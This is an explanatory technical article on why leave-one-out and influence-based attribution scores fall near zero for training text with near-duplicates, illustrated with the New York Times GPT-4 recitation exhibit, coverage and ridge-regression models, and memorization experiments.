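# Near-duplicate training data and near-zero leave-one-out attribution

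## Leave-one-out scores, memorization and repeated text

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for what a machine-learning model does. The most direct method is to leave one example out of the training data, train the model again and compare the two models. If the new model behaves differently, the missing example mattered. Researchers use this comparison, or approximations that need less computation, to explain predictions, find mislabelled data and study what models memorize. When the same text occurs many times in the training data, as text from the web often does, removing one occurrence can change almost nothing, even if the model reproduces the text nearly word for word.

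News articles are a good example. In December 2023 the New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement. For an exhibit to its complaint, The New York Times (2023) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 the openings of one hundred articles and printed each continuation beside the original. GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of one article, a 2019 investigation into loans to New York taxi drivers, with few changes. It dropped the word "signature" before "yellow cabs" and skipped a passage on what the city had earned from selling taxi permits. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal essay on memorization, describes the general pattern. The model receives the start of an article and produces hundreds of words of what follows, with scattered differences.

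OpenAI (2024) replied within two weeks that the recited articles seemed to be years old and to have "proliferated on multiple third-party websites", and that memorization is more common when content appears more than once in the training data. In a brief for a parallel suit by book authors, OpenAI (2026) added that the same news excerpt may appear in a model's training data hundreds of times from different sources, and that duplication is one of the most significant drivers of memorization. OpenAI is a defendant in these suits, but independent research also supports the link between repetition and recitation. The company also disputes how much recitation matters in practice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports 24 verbatim instances in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling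 in early November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Suppose that forty websites carry the taxi article and that all forty pages are in the training data. If we remove one page and retrain, the new model very probably continues the article as the old one did, because thirty-nine copies remain. The removed page therefore gets a score close to zero. The same is true of every other page, including the one on the Times's own site. Anyone who added up the forty scores would conclude that the article had hardly any part in the recitation, although without those pages the model would have had no full text of it to learn from.

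### The leave-one-out score

Write $D$ for the training data, $A$ for the training procedure, and $A(D)$ for the model that results. Let $L(z; A(D))$ be that model's loss on a text $z$. For a language model, the loss is the average, over the tokens of the text (words or pieces of words), of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Good prediction means low loss. The leave-one-out score of a training example $x$ for a target $z$ is

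$$\mathrm{LOO}(x \to z) = L(z;\, A(D \setminus \{x\})) - L(z;\, A(D)).$$

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) calls the same quantity "true influence" and credits it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. The score is positive if the loss on $z$ rises when $x$ is absent, meaning that $x$ helped, and negative if $x$ made the prediction worse. The target can be a new text, a text the model generated, or $x$ itself. Other outputs can replace the loss, such as the probability that the model recites a given passage.

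A score can be near zero in two senses. First, it may be too small to matter for a particular use. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.01 means that the typical probability per token falls by about one percent when $x$ is absent, but over a passage of 100 tokens this cuts the probability of the exact wording to about 37 percent of what it was. Second, the score may be too small to distinguish from zero. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end with slightly different losses, and an effect smaller than that difference is hard to detect.

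This randomness is one of two reasons why almost nobody computes leave-one-out scores for language models directly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that a single pair of training runs gives too weak a signal against the noise. The other reason is the amount of computation, since each example needs its own training run. The datasets in their study held $2^{21}$ documents each, which is small by the standards of commercial models. Retraining once per document would still have taken more than two million runs, before any repetition to average out the noise.

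### Influence functions

An influence function is a first-order estimate of the leave-one-out score that needs no retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from statistics to modern machine learning. They call retraining for each removed point "prohibitively slow" and replace removal with a small change of weight. In ordinary training each of the $n$ examples carries a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to $x$, and the best parameters shift slightly. Removing $x$ is the case $\varepsilon = -1/n$. One can therefore calculate how fast the parameters move as $\varepsilon$ leaves zero, and extend that slope in a straight line to $-1/n$. With the sign convention above, the result is

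$$\mathrm{LOO}(x \to z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x).$$

The gradients $\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla L(x)$ are the directions of parameter change that raise the loss on $z$ and on $x$ fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The estimate is large when the same parameter change would lower the loss on both texts and the training loss curves little in that direction.

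For a model with a billion parameters the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods compute products of the Hessian and a vector instead of writing out the whole matrix. These products take time and memory in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of examples in a batch, as *Scaling Up Influence Functions* explains. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, point out that the derivation also needs a strictly convex loss, meaning one with a single lowest point, and a positive-definite Hessian. Deep networks do not generally satisfy either condition. The estimates are also hard to check, because the true scores are usually missing.

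Influence functions do not solve the problem of duplication, because they estimate the effect of removing one example while everything else stays in place. If forty copies of an article each have a true leave-one-out score near zero, an accurate influence function gives each copy a small score, and a large score would be an approximation error.

### Averaging over random subsets

Another way around the cost is to train a moderate number of models, each on a random part of the data, and to reuse them for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, developed this estimator for classification models, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to language models. Let $S$ be a random subset of $D$, and let $M(A(S), z)$ be some measure of how well the model trained on $S$ does on $z$. The counterfactual influence of $x$ on $z$ is

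$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow z) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), z)].$$

The first term is the average performance on $z$ of models whose training data included $x$, and the second is the average for models whose training data did not. Self-influence is the special case in which the target is the training example itself:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x).$$

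Zhang and colleagues call this score counterfactual memorization. Their measure $M$ is per-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct given the true preceding text. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss instead and reverses the subtraction, so a positive number still means that $x$ helped.

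To estimate these quantities, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models were trained on it (the IN models) and about 300 were not (the OUT models). The estimate is the mean accuracy of the IN models on the target minus that of the OUT models. The same 400 models can be used for every document in a collection, because only the grouping changes. To check whether 400 models were enough, the researchers compared the document rankings from separate sets of models. Agreement was already levelling off near its maximum at 96 models per set.

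An all-capitals announcement by the American Jewish Congress scored about 0.65 on this scale, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy about 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. A notice about new stock options, one of many that differ mainly in company names and figures, scored 0.036.

Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences, but the two can differ for text with copies. Removing one example from the full dataset leaves all its copies in place, whereas a random quarter of the data omits any given copy three times out of four. A document with a single copy can therefore have a leave-one-out score near zero and still show a noticeable self-influence, because many of the OUT models were trained on neither version.

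### Two meanings of memorization

Researchers use the word "memorization" for two properties that are easy to confuse. One is that the model can reproduce a training text. The usual test is extraction, which means prompting the model with the beginning of the text and comparing its continuation with the original. Some studies count only exact matches, while others accept close ones. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) gave models the first 32 tokens of a document and counted a continuation as copied if it was more than 80 percent similar to the real one. Meeus and colleagues take a broader definition from earlier work, which counts training text that the model produces in response to any prompt. The exhibit in the Times case is evidence of extraction.

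The other property, which self-influence measures, is that the model's success on a text depends on this particular training example. Neither property implies the other. A rare document may have high self-influence because training on it greatly improves next-token prediction, while the model still makes errors when generating the whole passage from its own previous output. A model may also recite a famous speech perfectly even though removing any single page that contains it makes no difference.

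Duplicating a text makes it easier to extract from a model but lowers its self-influence. Each further copy trains the model on the same sequence again, so the model becomes more likely to reproduce it. Self-influence is the average performance of the IN models, which are trained on a given copy, minus that of the OUT models, which are not. The OUT models still train on the other copies, so their performance rises towards that of the IN models. In an invented example, IN models predict 90 percent of a unique article's tokens correctly and OUT models predict 40 percent, so the self-influence is 0.50. If many sites carry the same article, the figures might be 99 and 98 percent. The self-influence would then be only 0.01, even though both groups of models predict the text more accurately.

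Whether a low score on repeated text is a defect depends on what the score is used for. Zhang and colleagues chose the measure because it filters out common phrases, templates and public knowledge, and leaves the rare details that a model could have learned from only one place. For that purpose, a low score on a widely copied article is correct. Meeus and colleagues argue that self-influence alone can severely underestimate the risk that a model will reveal its training text. Both positions are consistent with the same formula, and a low score is misleading only when someone reads it as a measure of how well the model has learned the text.

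### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a second occurrence of the same text. For example, the news collection RealNews contains the same Reuters report on archaeologists in an Israeli desert cave twice, under web addresses that differ only in "http" and "https".

A near-duplicate differs from another text by small edits. For example, Lee and colleagues found two news items that were identical except that one began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". In Meeus and colleagues' formal definition, the distance between the two texts is greater than zero and smaller than some $\varepsilon$. Researchers choose the distance measure and $\varepsilon$, and their choices vary. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8, and Zhang and colleagues required one above 0.7, where 1 means identical.

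A semantic duplicate has the same meaning in different words or another language. Zhang and colleagues found an example in RealNews, in two sites' reports of an ice hockey game in Anaheim. In one report, fans "might have been lost without their programs"; in the other, they needed programs to identify the players. Other sentences in the two reports match word for word, so the categories of duplicate can overlap. A Spanish translation of either report would be a clearer case of a semantic duplicate, and comparing the wording would not detect it.

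Web corpora contain many duplicates because news sites reprint one another's articles, websites generate pages from templates by changing a name or a date, and the same licences and automated replies appear in many places. Exact-match filters miss much of this material. Lee and colleagues marked 13.63 percent of the examples in RealNews as near-duplicates, even though its creators had already tried to remove repeated articles.

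## Why removing one copy barely changes the model

The same problem arises in data valuation, which estimates how much each training example is worth, sometimes to pay the person who supplied it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, looked for a fair way to assign these values and rejected the leave-one-out score as unfair. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, credit them with observing that an example's leave-one-out score falls sharply once the training set contains a similar example.

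In an earlier version of *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions for a fair value. A point that never changes performance must get zero, two points that contribute equally to every subset of the other data must get equal values, and a point's value for the sum of two performance measures must be the sum of its values for each. Leave-one-out scores satisfy all three conditions as worded, although the paper claims they don't. For example, two copies of a record meet the second condition because they get equal scores, even if both scores are zero.

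Copies make leave-one-out scores violate a fourth condition, which game theorists call efficiency. It requires the values of all the points to add up to the performance gained from the whole dataset. If every record has a copy and one copy is as good as two, every leave-one-out score is zero, so the scores add up to zero however well the model performs. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed instead, satisfies this condition because it averages a point's contribution over all orders in which the data could be added.

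### The coverage model

The effect is easiest to prove when any one member of a duplicate cluster gives the model everything that the whole cluster could. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse this case. They divide the training data into groups and assume that the model pays a fixed cost for each group with no example in its training set. The same idea can be written as a benefit. Let the clusters be $C_1, \dots, C_K$, and let $u_k > 0$ be the benefit of having cluster $C_k$ represented. The performance of a model trained on a subset $S$ is then

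$$v(S) = u_1 r_1(S) + u_2 r_2(S) + \dots + u_K r_K(S),$$

where the indicator $r_k(S)$ equals 1 if $S$ contains at least one member of $C_k$ and 0 otherwise. This is the coverage model. Because $v$ measures performance, not loss, the leave-one-out score of $x$ is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{x\})$.

Suppose that $x$ belongs to a cluster with at least two members. Removing $x$ leaves at least one other member in the training data, so the cluster's indicator stays at 1. The other clusters are unaffected, so performance stays exactly the same and the score of $x$ is zero. The same argument applies to every member of the cluster, so they all score zero, even though removing them all would lower performance by $u_k$. If $x$ is the only member of its cluster, removing it changes the indicator to 0, and its score is $u_k$.

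Bai and Zhi state four assumptions:

- One example from a group gives the model the group's full benefit.
- The model cannot tell members of the same group apart.
- All groups have the same size and the same cost if they are missing.
- The correct answer varies between groups but not within them.

They do not claim that any of these assumptions holds exactly for real data. The zero scores require the first assumption but not all the others. Groups can differ in size and importance, as long as each has at least two members, because the proof treats one group at a time. The fourth assumption connects the model to actual prediction errors, since one example cannot represent its group if the group's members have different correct answers.

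To see how far real data depart from this ideal, Bai and Zhi grouped images by features from a pretrained vision model. Differences between groups accounted for 46 to 74 percent of the variation in what the model had to predict. The rest was among images in the same group, so a single representative would miss some of it. The approach failed on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, because the features did not separate the subgroups that mattered.

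The model fits better in a simulation built to resemble it, with ten classes and a simple linear learner. When training points were added to randomly chosen sets of other points, about 40 percent of additions gave a large gain and 57 percent gave almost none, with little in between. Training on the ten points with the highest leave-one-out scores gave 26 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for ten random points and 90 percent for ten points chosen to cover as many groups as possible.

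### Eight points in four clusters

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) gives the example of a small neural network trained to separate two classes using eight points in four clusters of sizes 3, 2, 2 and 1. The model correctly classifies the test points near a cluster as long as at least one member of that cluster remains in the training set. Removing the whole cluster moves the boundary between the classes far enough that the model misclassifies those test points.

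The one point with no near-duplicate gets a positive leave-one-out score, and the other seven score zero. If each of the four clusters is worth the same amount $u$, the eight scores add up to $u$, while the whole dataset is worth $4u$. The single point is no more useful to the model than any other cluster, and it scores higher only because nothing else in the training data can replace it.

Brajovic and colleagues are interested in data pruning, the deletion of training examples that a model can do without. Four of the seven zero-scoring points can be deleted without loss, namely two from the cluster of three and one from each pair. Each remaining point is then the last of its cluster and has a score of $u$. Pruning by the original scores would allow all seven to be deleted in any order, which would remove three clusters and lose $3u$. Those scores were correct when calculated, but they applied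 only to the first deletion.

Copies can have the same effect in models that do not follow the coverage formula. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that labels a new point by a vote among its five nearest training points. In their two-dimensional dataset, only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out scores. When they added one copy of every point, all the leave-one-out scores became zero. Most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values, which average over many subsets of the data, remained non-zero.

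With two classes and five voters, this happens for any dataset in which no two distinct points are equally far from the new one. Call the three nearest distinct points $a$, $b$ and $c$. Once every point has a copy, the five voters are both copies of $a$, both copies of $b$ and one copy of $c$. The majority label among the three points wins, because either $a$ and $b$ share a label or the label of $c$ breaks the tie. If one copy of $a$ is removed, the second copy of $c$ becomes a voter. Then $a$ has one vote and $b$ and $c$ have two each, and the majority label among the three still wins. The same is true after removing a copy of $b$ or $c$, and removing a more distant point does not change the voters.

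Together, the copies can still change some predictions, because only three distinct points decide the label after the duplication, down from five.

### Training on random subsets

Unlike a leave-one-out score, counterfactual influence uses random subsets of the data, some of which lack the other copies of $x$. The coverage model gives a simple formula for how much difference this makes.

Suppose that a cluster has $m$ copies and benefit $u$, and that each example enters the training subset independently with probability $p$. If the subset includes a particular copy $x$, the model certainly gets the benefit. If it does not, the model still gets the benefit unless all $m-1$ other copies are missing too, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{m-1}$. Benefits from other clusters are the same on average in both cases and cancel. The score of one copy is therefore

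$$u - u\left[1 - (1-p)^{m-1}\right] = u\,(1-p)^{m-1}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, each subset contains almost all the data, and the score approaches the leave-one-out score, which is $u$ for an example with only one copy and zero for each copy when there are two or more. Lower values of $p$ give each duplicate more credit because the other copies are absent from the subset more often.

In the 2021 study of counterfactual memorization by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, $p$ was about 0.25. At that rate, each further copy reduces the score by a quarter. One of two copies would score $0.75u$, one of five $0.32u$ and one of ten $0.075u$. If forty pages carried the same newspaper article, each would score about $0.00001u$. Sampling a quarter of the data therefore helps a lot with pairs but hardly at all with widely republished text. These scores are calculated from the formula and are not measurements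 from the study.

A much lower sampling rate would help with larger clusters. Brajovic and colleagues set $p$ to 0.03 in their main experiments. At that rate, one of ten copies would score $0.76u$ and one of forty $0.30u$. But a model trained on 3 percent of the data may differ greatly from the model being explained. Their benchmark datasets had 1,000 training examples each, so a typical model was trained on about thirty. Such a small sample does not matter in the coverage model, because one copy is enough. A language model, however, may need to train on an article many times before it can recite it. With forty copies in the full dataset, a 3 percent sample contains 1.2 of them on average, so the recitation the researcher wants to trace might not occur in any of the sampled models.

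Wang and colleagues describe the same contrast by considering the average gain from adding an example to a random subset of each size, from the empty set to all the other data. The leave-one-out score uses only the gain for the largest subset. They expect the gain to shrink as the subset grows, because other examples increasingly make up for the missing one, and they observed this in experiments with fine-tuned language models. Exact copies are the extreme case, but less similar examples can also compensate for one another.

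The sign of an attribution score marks a training example as helpful or harmful. To test how reliable the sign is, one can keep the example and redraw the rest of the training data from the same source. For an example that is consistently helpful or consistently harmful, the probability of the wrong sign is provably at most the variance of the score divided by the square of its average. If the new datasets usually contain copies of the example, its average score is close to zero. The bound then exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the probability of a wrong sign. The sign may still be correct, but a small positive score on duplicated text is weak evidence that the text helped.

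### When each copy adds a little

A second copy adds nothing in the coverage model, but in ordinary training repetition often keeps improving the fit, though by less each time. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, shows this with a single parameter. The calculation below is an illustration, not an experimental result.

Take $m$ identical training points, each with one input feature equal to 1 and the label 1. The model has one weight $w$, which is also its prediction for this input. With a penalty of 1, training chooses the $w$ that minimizes

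$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m\,(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2.$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the correct label and the second pulls it towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = m/(m+1)$. With one copy the prediction is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows. If one copy leaves, the prediction falls by

$$\frac{m}{m+1} - \frac{m-1}{m} = \frac{1}{m(m+1)}.$$

If all of them leave, only the penalty remains and the prediction falls to zero.

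| Copies | Prediction | Fall if one copy leaves | Fall if all copies leave | Influence estimate for one copy | Sum of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.833 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

Increasing the number of copies from one to ten makes the effect of removing a single copy 55 times smaller, but nearly doubles the effect of removing them all. The leave-one-out scores are never exactly zero, because each copy moves the prediction a little closer to 1. When the number of copies $m$ is large, each score shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$, so even the sum of all $m$ scores tends to zero.

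The penalty determines how easily the copies replace one another. With a penalty of $\lambda$ instead of 1, the prediction is $m/(m+\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, one copy is enough to fit the label exactly, as in the coverage model. When $\lambda$ is large, the copies barely replace one another because the model learns so little from them. For example, with ten copies and $\lambda = 100$, the prediction is only 0.091. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.0083, and ten times that is 0.083, close to the 0.091 drop from removing all ten.

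With ten copies, the score of a single copy is almost the same under the weak penalty (0.009) as under the strong one (0.008). But removing the whole cluster lowers the prediction by 0.909 under the weak penalty and by 0.091 under the strong one, so you can't tell from a single copy's score how much the cluster affects the prediction.

### Why influence estimates do not add up

Influence functions also give each copy a small score. Adding up the scores of all the copies can still give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect, as the ridge example shows.

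With a single weight, the Hessian in the influence formula is just one number, the second derivative. At the trained weight, each copy has a gradient of $w - 1 = -1/(m+1)$, and the second derivative of the total objective is $m+1$. The estimated fall in the prediction when one copy leaves is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m+1} \times \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{1}{(m+1)^2}.$$

The factor $1/n$ in the earlier formula is absent because this objective adds up the losses instead of averaging them.

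With ten copies, the influence estimate for a single copy is 0.0083, about 9 percent below the true leave-one-out effect of 0.0091. But the ten estimates add up to 0.083, while removing all ten copies lowers the prediction by 0.909, eleven times as much. For $m$ copies, the sum is too small by a factor of $m+1$. Ten exact leave-one-out scores would still add up to only 0.091, so most of the error comes from adding the scores, not from the influence approximation.

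If we remove the copies one at a time and refit the model after each removal, most of the drop in the prediction comes from the last two removals. The first removal lowers the prediction by 0.009, the second by 0.011, the ninth by 0.167, and the tenth by 0.5. All ten drops add up to the full 0.909. Adding the ten copies' leave-one-out scores gives only about 0.09, because each score measures the drop from removing one copy while the other nine remain.

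The Hessian causes the same problem in the influence calculation. All ten estimates use a second derivative of 11, which includes the ten copies being removed. Without the copies, it is 1. Recalculating both the gradient and the second derivative without the copies gives the exact answer in a single step, because the objective is quadratic. That calculation requires deciding in advance which examples to group together.

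Some practical methods add influence estimates together. Brajovic and colleagues describe a pruning method by Yang and colleagues that estimates how far each deletion would move the model's parameters, then selects a set of examples to delete whose estimated movements add up to as little as possible. In the ridge example with ten copies, such a method would estimate the effect of deleting the whole cluster at less than a tenth of its true size, so it could delete every copy. Brajovic and colleagues note that the method inherits the limitations of leave-one-out scores.

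Their benchmark gives mixed evidence on how much this matters in practice. On the pol dataset, the influence-based method did worse than random deletion at every pruning level tested. On the nomao dataset, it beat their own method at five of the six levels. They did not test whether duplicates caused these differences. Their own method also adds up scores for individual examples, but it calculates them by training on random subsets and limits how much credit any one test point can receive. They acknowledge that such scores are not truly additive either.

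### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can only partly replace one another. As another illustration, suppose a model represents two texts by feature vectors $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, each of length 1. Their similarity is the cosine $c$ of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Both texts have the label 1, and training finds the shortest weight vector that fits both labels exactly. This is minimum-norm fitting, the limit of ridge regression as the penalty approaches zero.

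A model trained on both texts predicts 1 for each. After $\phi_2$ is removed from the training data, the shortest weight vector that still predicts 1 for $\phi_1$ is $\phi_1$ itself, and its prediction for $\phi_2$ is $\phi_1 \cdot \phi_2 = c$. Removing the second text therefore changes the prediction for that text by $1 - c$, which is 0.5 at a cosine of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.01 at 0.99. Removing both texts changes the prediction by 1, whatever the cosine. If the leave-one-out score is measured in squared error, it is even smaller: $(1-c)^2$, or 0.0025 at a cosine of 0.95.

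The effect of removing $\phi_2$ depends on the prediction target. If the target has only the features in which $\phi_2$ differs from $\phi_1$, scaled to length 1, the prediction changes by $\sqrt{(1-c)/(1+c)}$. At a cosine of 0.95, this is 0.16, about three times the change in the prediction for $\phi_2$ itself.

The effect of removing a copy also depends on the labels. If $\phi_1$ has the label 1 and $\phi_2$ has the label 0, removing $\phi_2$ moves the prediction for $\phi_2$ from 0 to $c$. At a cosine of 0.95, the prediction changes by 0.95 because the remaining text pulls it towards the wrong answer. Two versions of a news report that differ only in one corrected figure could behave this way for a question about that figure, but be interchangeable for most other purposes.

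Bai and Zhi treat near-duplicates more generally by subtracting from a new training point's feature vector everything that a combination of the existing points could reproduce. An exact duplicate has no remainder, so it adds nothing. If the point is a near-duplicate, a small remainder is left, and the point's value depends on how much the data vary in the direction of that remainder. Members of a group that differ only by small random noise vary little in that direction, so the value of a further member is at most proportional to the square of the noise level.

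In the simulation, adding a point from a group that already had a representative reduced the loss by about 0.004, compared with 0.117 for a point from a missing group. Increasing the noise made the members of each group less alike. At the lowest noise level, choosing points to cover the groups was 35 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by leverage, which scores each point by its features regardless of which others have been selected. At higher noise levels, this advantage fell to about zero because the members of a group were no longer close substitutes.

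## Measured influence of documents that have copies

In June 2025, Meeus and colleagues measured how near-duplicates affect self-influence by planting them in a training set. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, on a small set of question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries answered from Wikipedia.

The dataset had 1,500 records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 duplicate clusters of five records with the same question. One record in each cluster had the original answer. In each of the other four, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen token of the answer with a random token from the model's vocabulary.

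The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 models for three epochs (passes through the training data) each. Each record had a one-half probability of being included in each model's training set, so about 500 models were trained with it (IN models) and about 500 without it (OUT models). The researchers used these models to estimate the influence of every record on every record, 2.25 million values in all.

To test extraction, the researchers prompted a model with a question, took the most probable token at each step, and compared the answer with the original using BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of the single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in the generated text also occur in the original. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the generated text is too short. Identical texts score 1, while an answer with many of the right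 words in a different order scores close to zero because it shares few of the longer sequences.

The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 (0.286) | 0.495 (0.133) |
| BLEU | 0.070 (0.114) | 0.363 (0.313) |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 (1.1) | 1.3 (0.3) |

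Training on a unique record multiplied the typical probability of each of its tokens by about 4.1, compared with only 1.6 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the model's answers to the questions in near-duplicated records overlapped with the original answers about five times as much. Using self-influence to find the records most at risk of extraction would therefore have selected the unique records, which were less at risk.

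A self-influence of 0.495 is well below 1.410, but it is not near zero. A BLEU of 0.363 is also far from recitation. In one example from the appendix, the model reproduced two sentences about the names that a fish wholesaler had considered for Chilean sea bass, but it called him John L. L. Smith instead of Lee Lantz and dated the name's invention to the 1960s instead of 1977. That answer scored 0.499. The unique records were hardly extractable, since their average of 0.070 is close to the 0.062 the model scored on a question from outside its training data.

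The number of exposures explains much of this. Over three epochs on the full dataset, the model trained on a unique answer three times and on some version of a duplicated answer fifteen times. The self-influence scores come from random halves of the data, where each record had, on average, two of its four near-duplicates. A leave-one-out score on the full dataset would probably be lower than 0.495, because all four near-duplicates would remain in the training data.

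### Five copies and the coverage prediction

The coverage formula from the previous section predicts that, with this experiment's five copies and a sampling rate of one half, each copy should have one sixteenth of the self-influence of a unique record, or about 0.09. The measured value is 0.495, or 35 percent of a unique record's self-influence. The calculation is only approximate, because it treats near-duplicates as exact duplicates and compares averages over different records, but the gap is too large for these approximations alone to explain.

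In the coverage model, a record with about one and a half perfect substitutes would score 35 percent. These records had four near-duplicates, which suggests that the copies were only partial substitutes for one another.

The altered tokens account for some of the gap. When a record has a random token in its answer, no other record in its cluster has that token in that position, and the other copies train the model to predict a different token there. In a 100-token record, the maximum length in the experiment, reducing the loss on that token by 10 would add 0.1 to the self-influence. That is about a quarter of the gap, and the share would be larger in shorter records.

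The rest probably comes from repetition, which keeps lowering the loss after the first copy. The ridge example from the previous section shows how this could work. With a penalty of 2, the prediction is 0.33 after one copy, 0.50 after two and 0.60 after three. If each of four other copies is present half the time, adding one more copy raises the prediction, on average, by 36 percent as much as the first copy does. The penalty was chosen to match a single measurement, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that gradually diminishing returns are enough to produce a gap of this size. When all four other copies are always present, as in a leave-one-out comparison, the figure falls to 14 percent, whereas the coverage model gives zero.

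*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether existing copies of a passage remove the effect of adding another. Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on passages from Wikipedia. With eight copies of a passage always in the training data, one more copy still lowered the loss on the last 56 tokens of the passage by about 0.08 per token, with the reduction spread fairly evenly across them. This made each token only about 8 percent more probable, but it made the exact wording of all 56 roughly 90 times as probable.

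This result conflicts with the coverage model's assumption that one example is enough. In this experiment, eight were not.

### Near-duplicates that occur naturally

Real near-duplicates usually differ by more than one random token. A news agency's story may get a new dateline or a local headline, or lose three paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues used such text unaltered in their 2021 study of counterfactual memorization, training each of their 400 models on a random quarter of the RealNews documents.

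About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents (1.9 percent) had at least one near-duplicate. This is much less than the 13.63 percent that Lee and colleagues found in RealNews with a stricter threshold. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept only part of the collection, which left many documents without their copies.

Among those 38,000 documents, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and self-influence was −0.39, so documents with more copies tended to have lower scores. In contrast, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that extraction becomes more common as the number of copies increases.

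A correlation of −0.39 means a straight line through the data explains about 15 percent of the variation in self-influence. The true dependence may be stronger, because in the coverage model most of the fall comes with the first few copies, and a straight line fits such a curve badly. Documents also differ in how hard they are to learn, regardless of how many copies they have. In the researchers' plot, documents with many near-duplicates all have low scores, while those with few have scores across the whole range.

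The number of copies also depends on the threshold for counting them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed every training sequence that shared a run of tokens with the target passages, then retrained the models. The retrained models still completed some of the passages, partly because looser matches remained in the data. A document with no near-duplicates under a given threshold may therefore still have substitutes.

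Templated pages are the clearest examples of low self-influence in the study. Besides the stock-option notices in RealNews, Zhang and colleagues found low scores for Wikipedia articles stating that a given place is an unincorporated community in a given Virginia county. In C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, one website with a similar page for every American postal code had very low scores throughout. The fixed wording of such a page appears on hundreds of others. Only the name of the place or county differs, and these few tokens hardly affect an accuracy averaged over the whole page.

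Influence is also divided among copies when the target is a document outside the training data. One copy of the Reuters report that occurs twice in RealNews was in the training set, and the other was in the validation set, the data held back for testing. The training copy had an influence of 0.378 on the validation copy, and its self-influence was also 0.378 because the two texts are identical. For an Associated Press story on Benedict XVI that appeared on two websites with slight differences, the influence was 0.121 and the self-influence was 0.165. Templated pages had little influence even on very similar targets, because the influence was divided among many other training pages.

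### What deduplication changed

If copies lower self-influence, removing them from the training data should raise the scores of the documents that remain. Zhang and colleagues estimated self-influence for C4 and for a version from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicates, and found no significant difference between the two distributions.

This is weak evidence against the effect of copies. Deduplication removed only about 3 percent of the documents, too few to change the whole distribution much, and it left many templated pages in place. For example, four placeholder pages for former pupils of American high schools remained, with self-influences between 0.021 and 0.037. They were identical except for the names of the person and the school, and their edit distances were near the deduplication threshold. Documents with high self-influence were mostly unaffected, as expected for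 text that had few copies.

A stronger test would compare each document's scores before and after its own copies were removed. Liu and colleagues came close to this by adding artificial near-duplicates of Wikipedia passages one group at a time. They measured how well an auditor who knew about the near-duplicates could distinguish models trained on the exact passage from models not trained on it, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). The result was 0.90 with no near-duplicates in the training data. At one fixed level of similarity, it fell to 0.81 with two exposures to near-duplicates, 0.62 with eight and 0.39 with sixteen.

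### Newer models and fewer epochs

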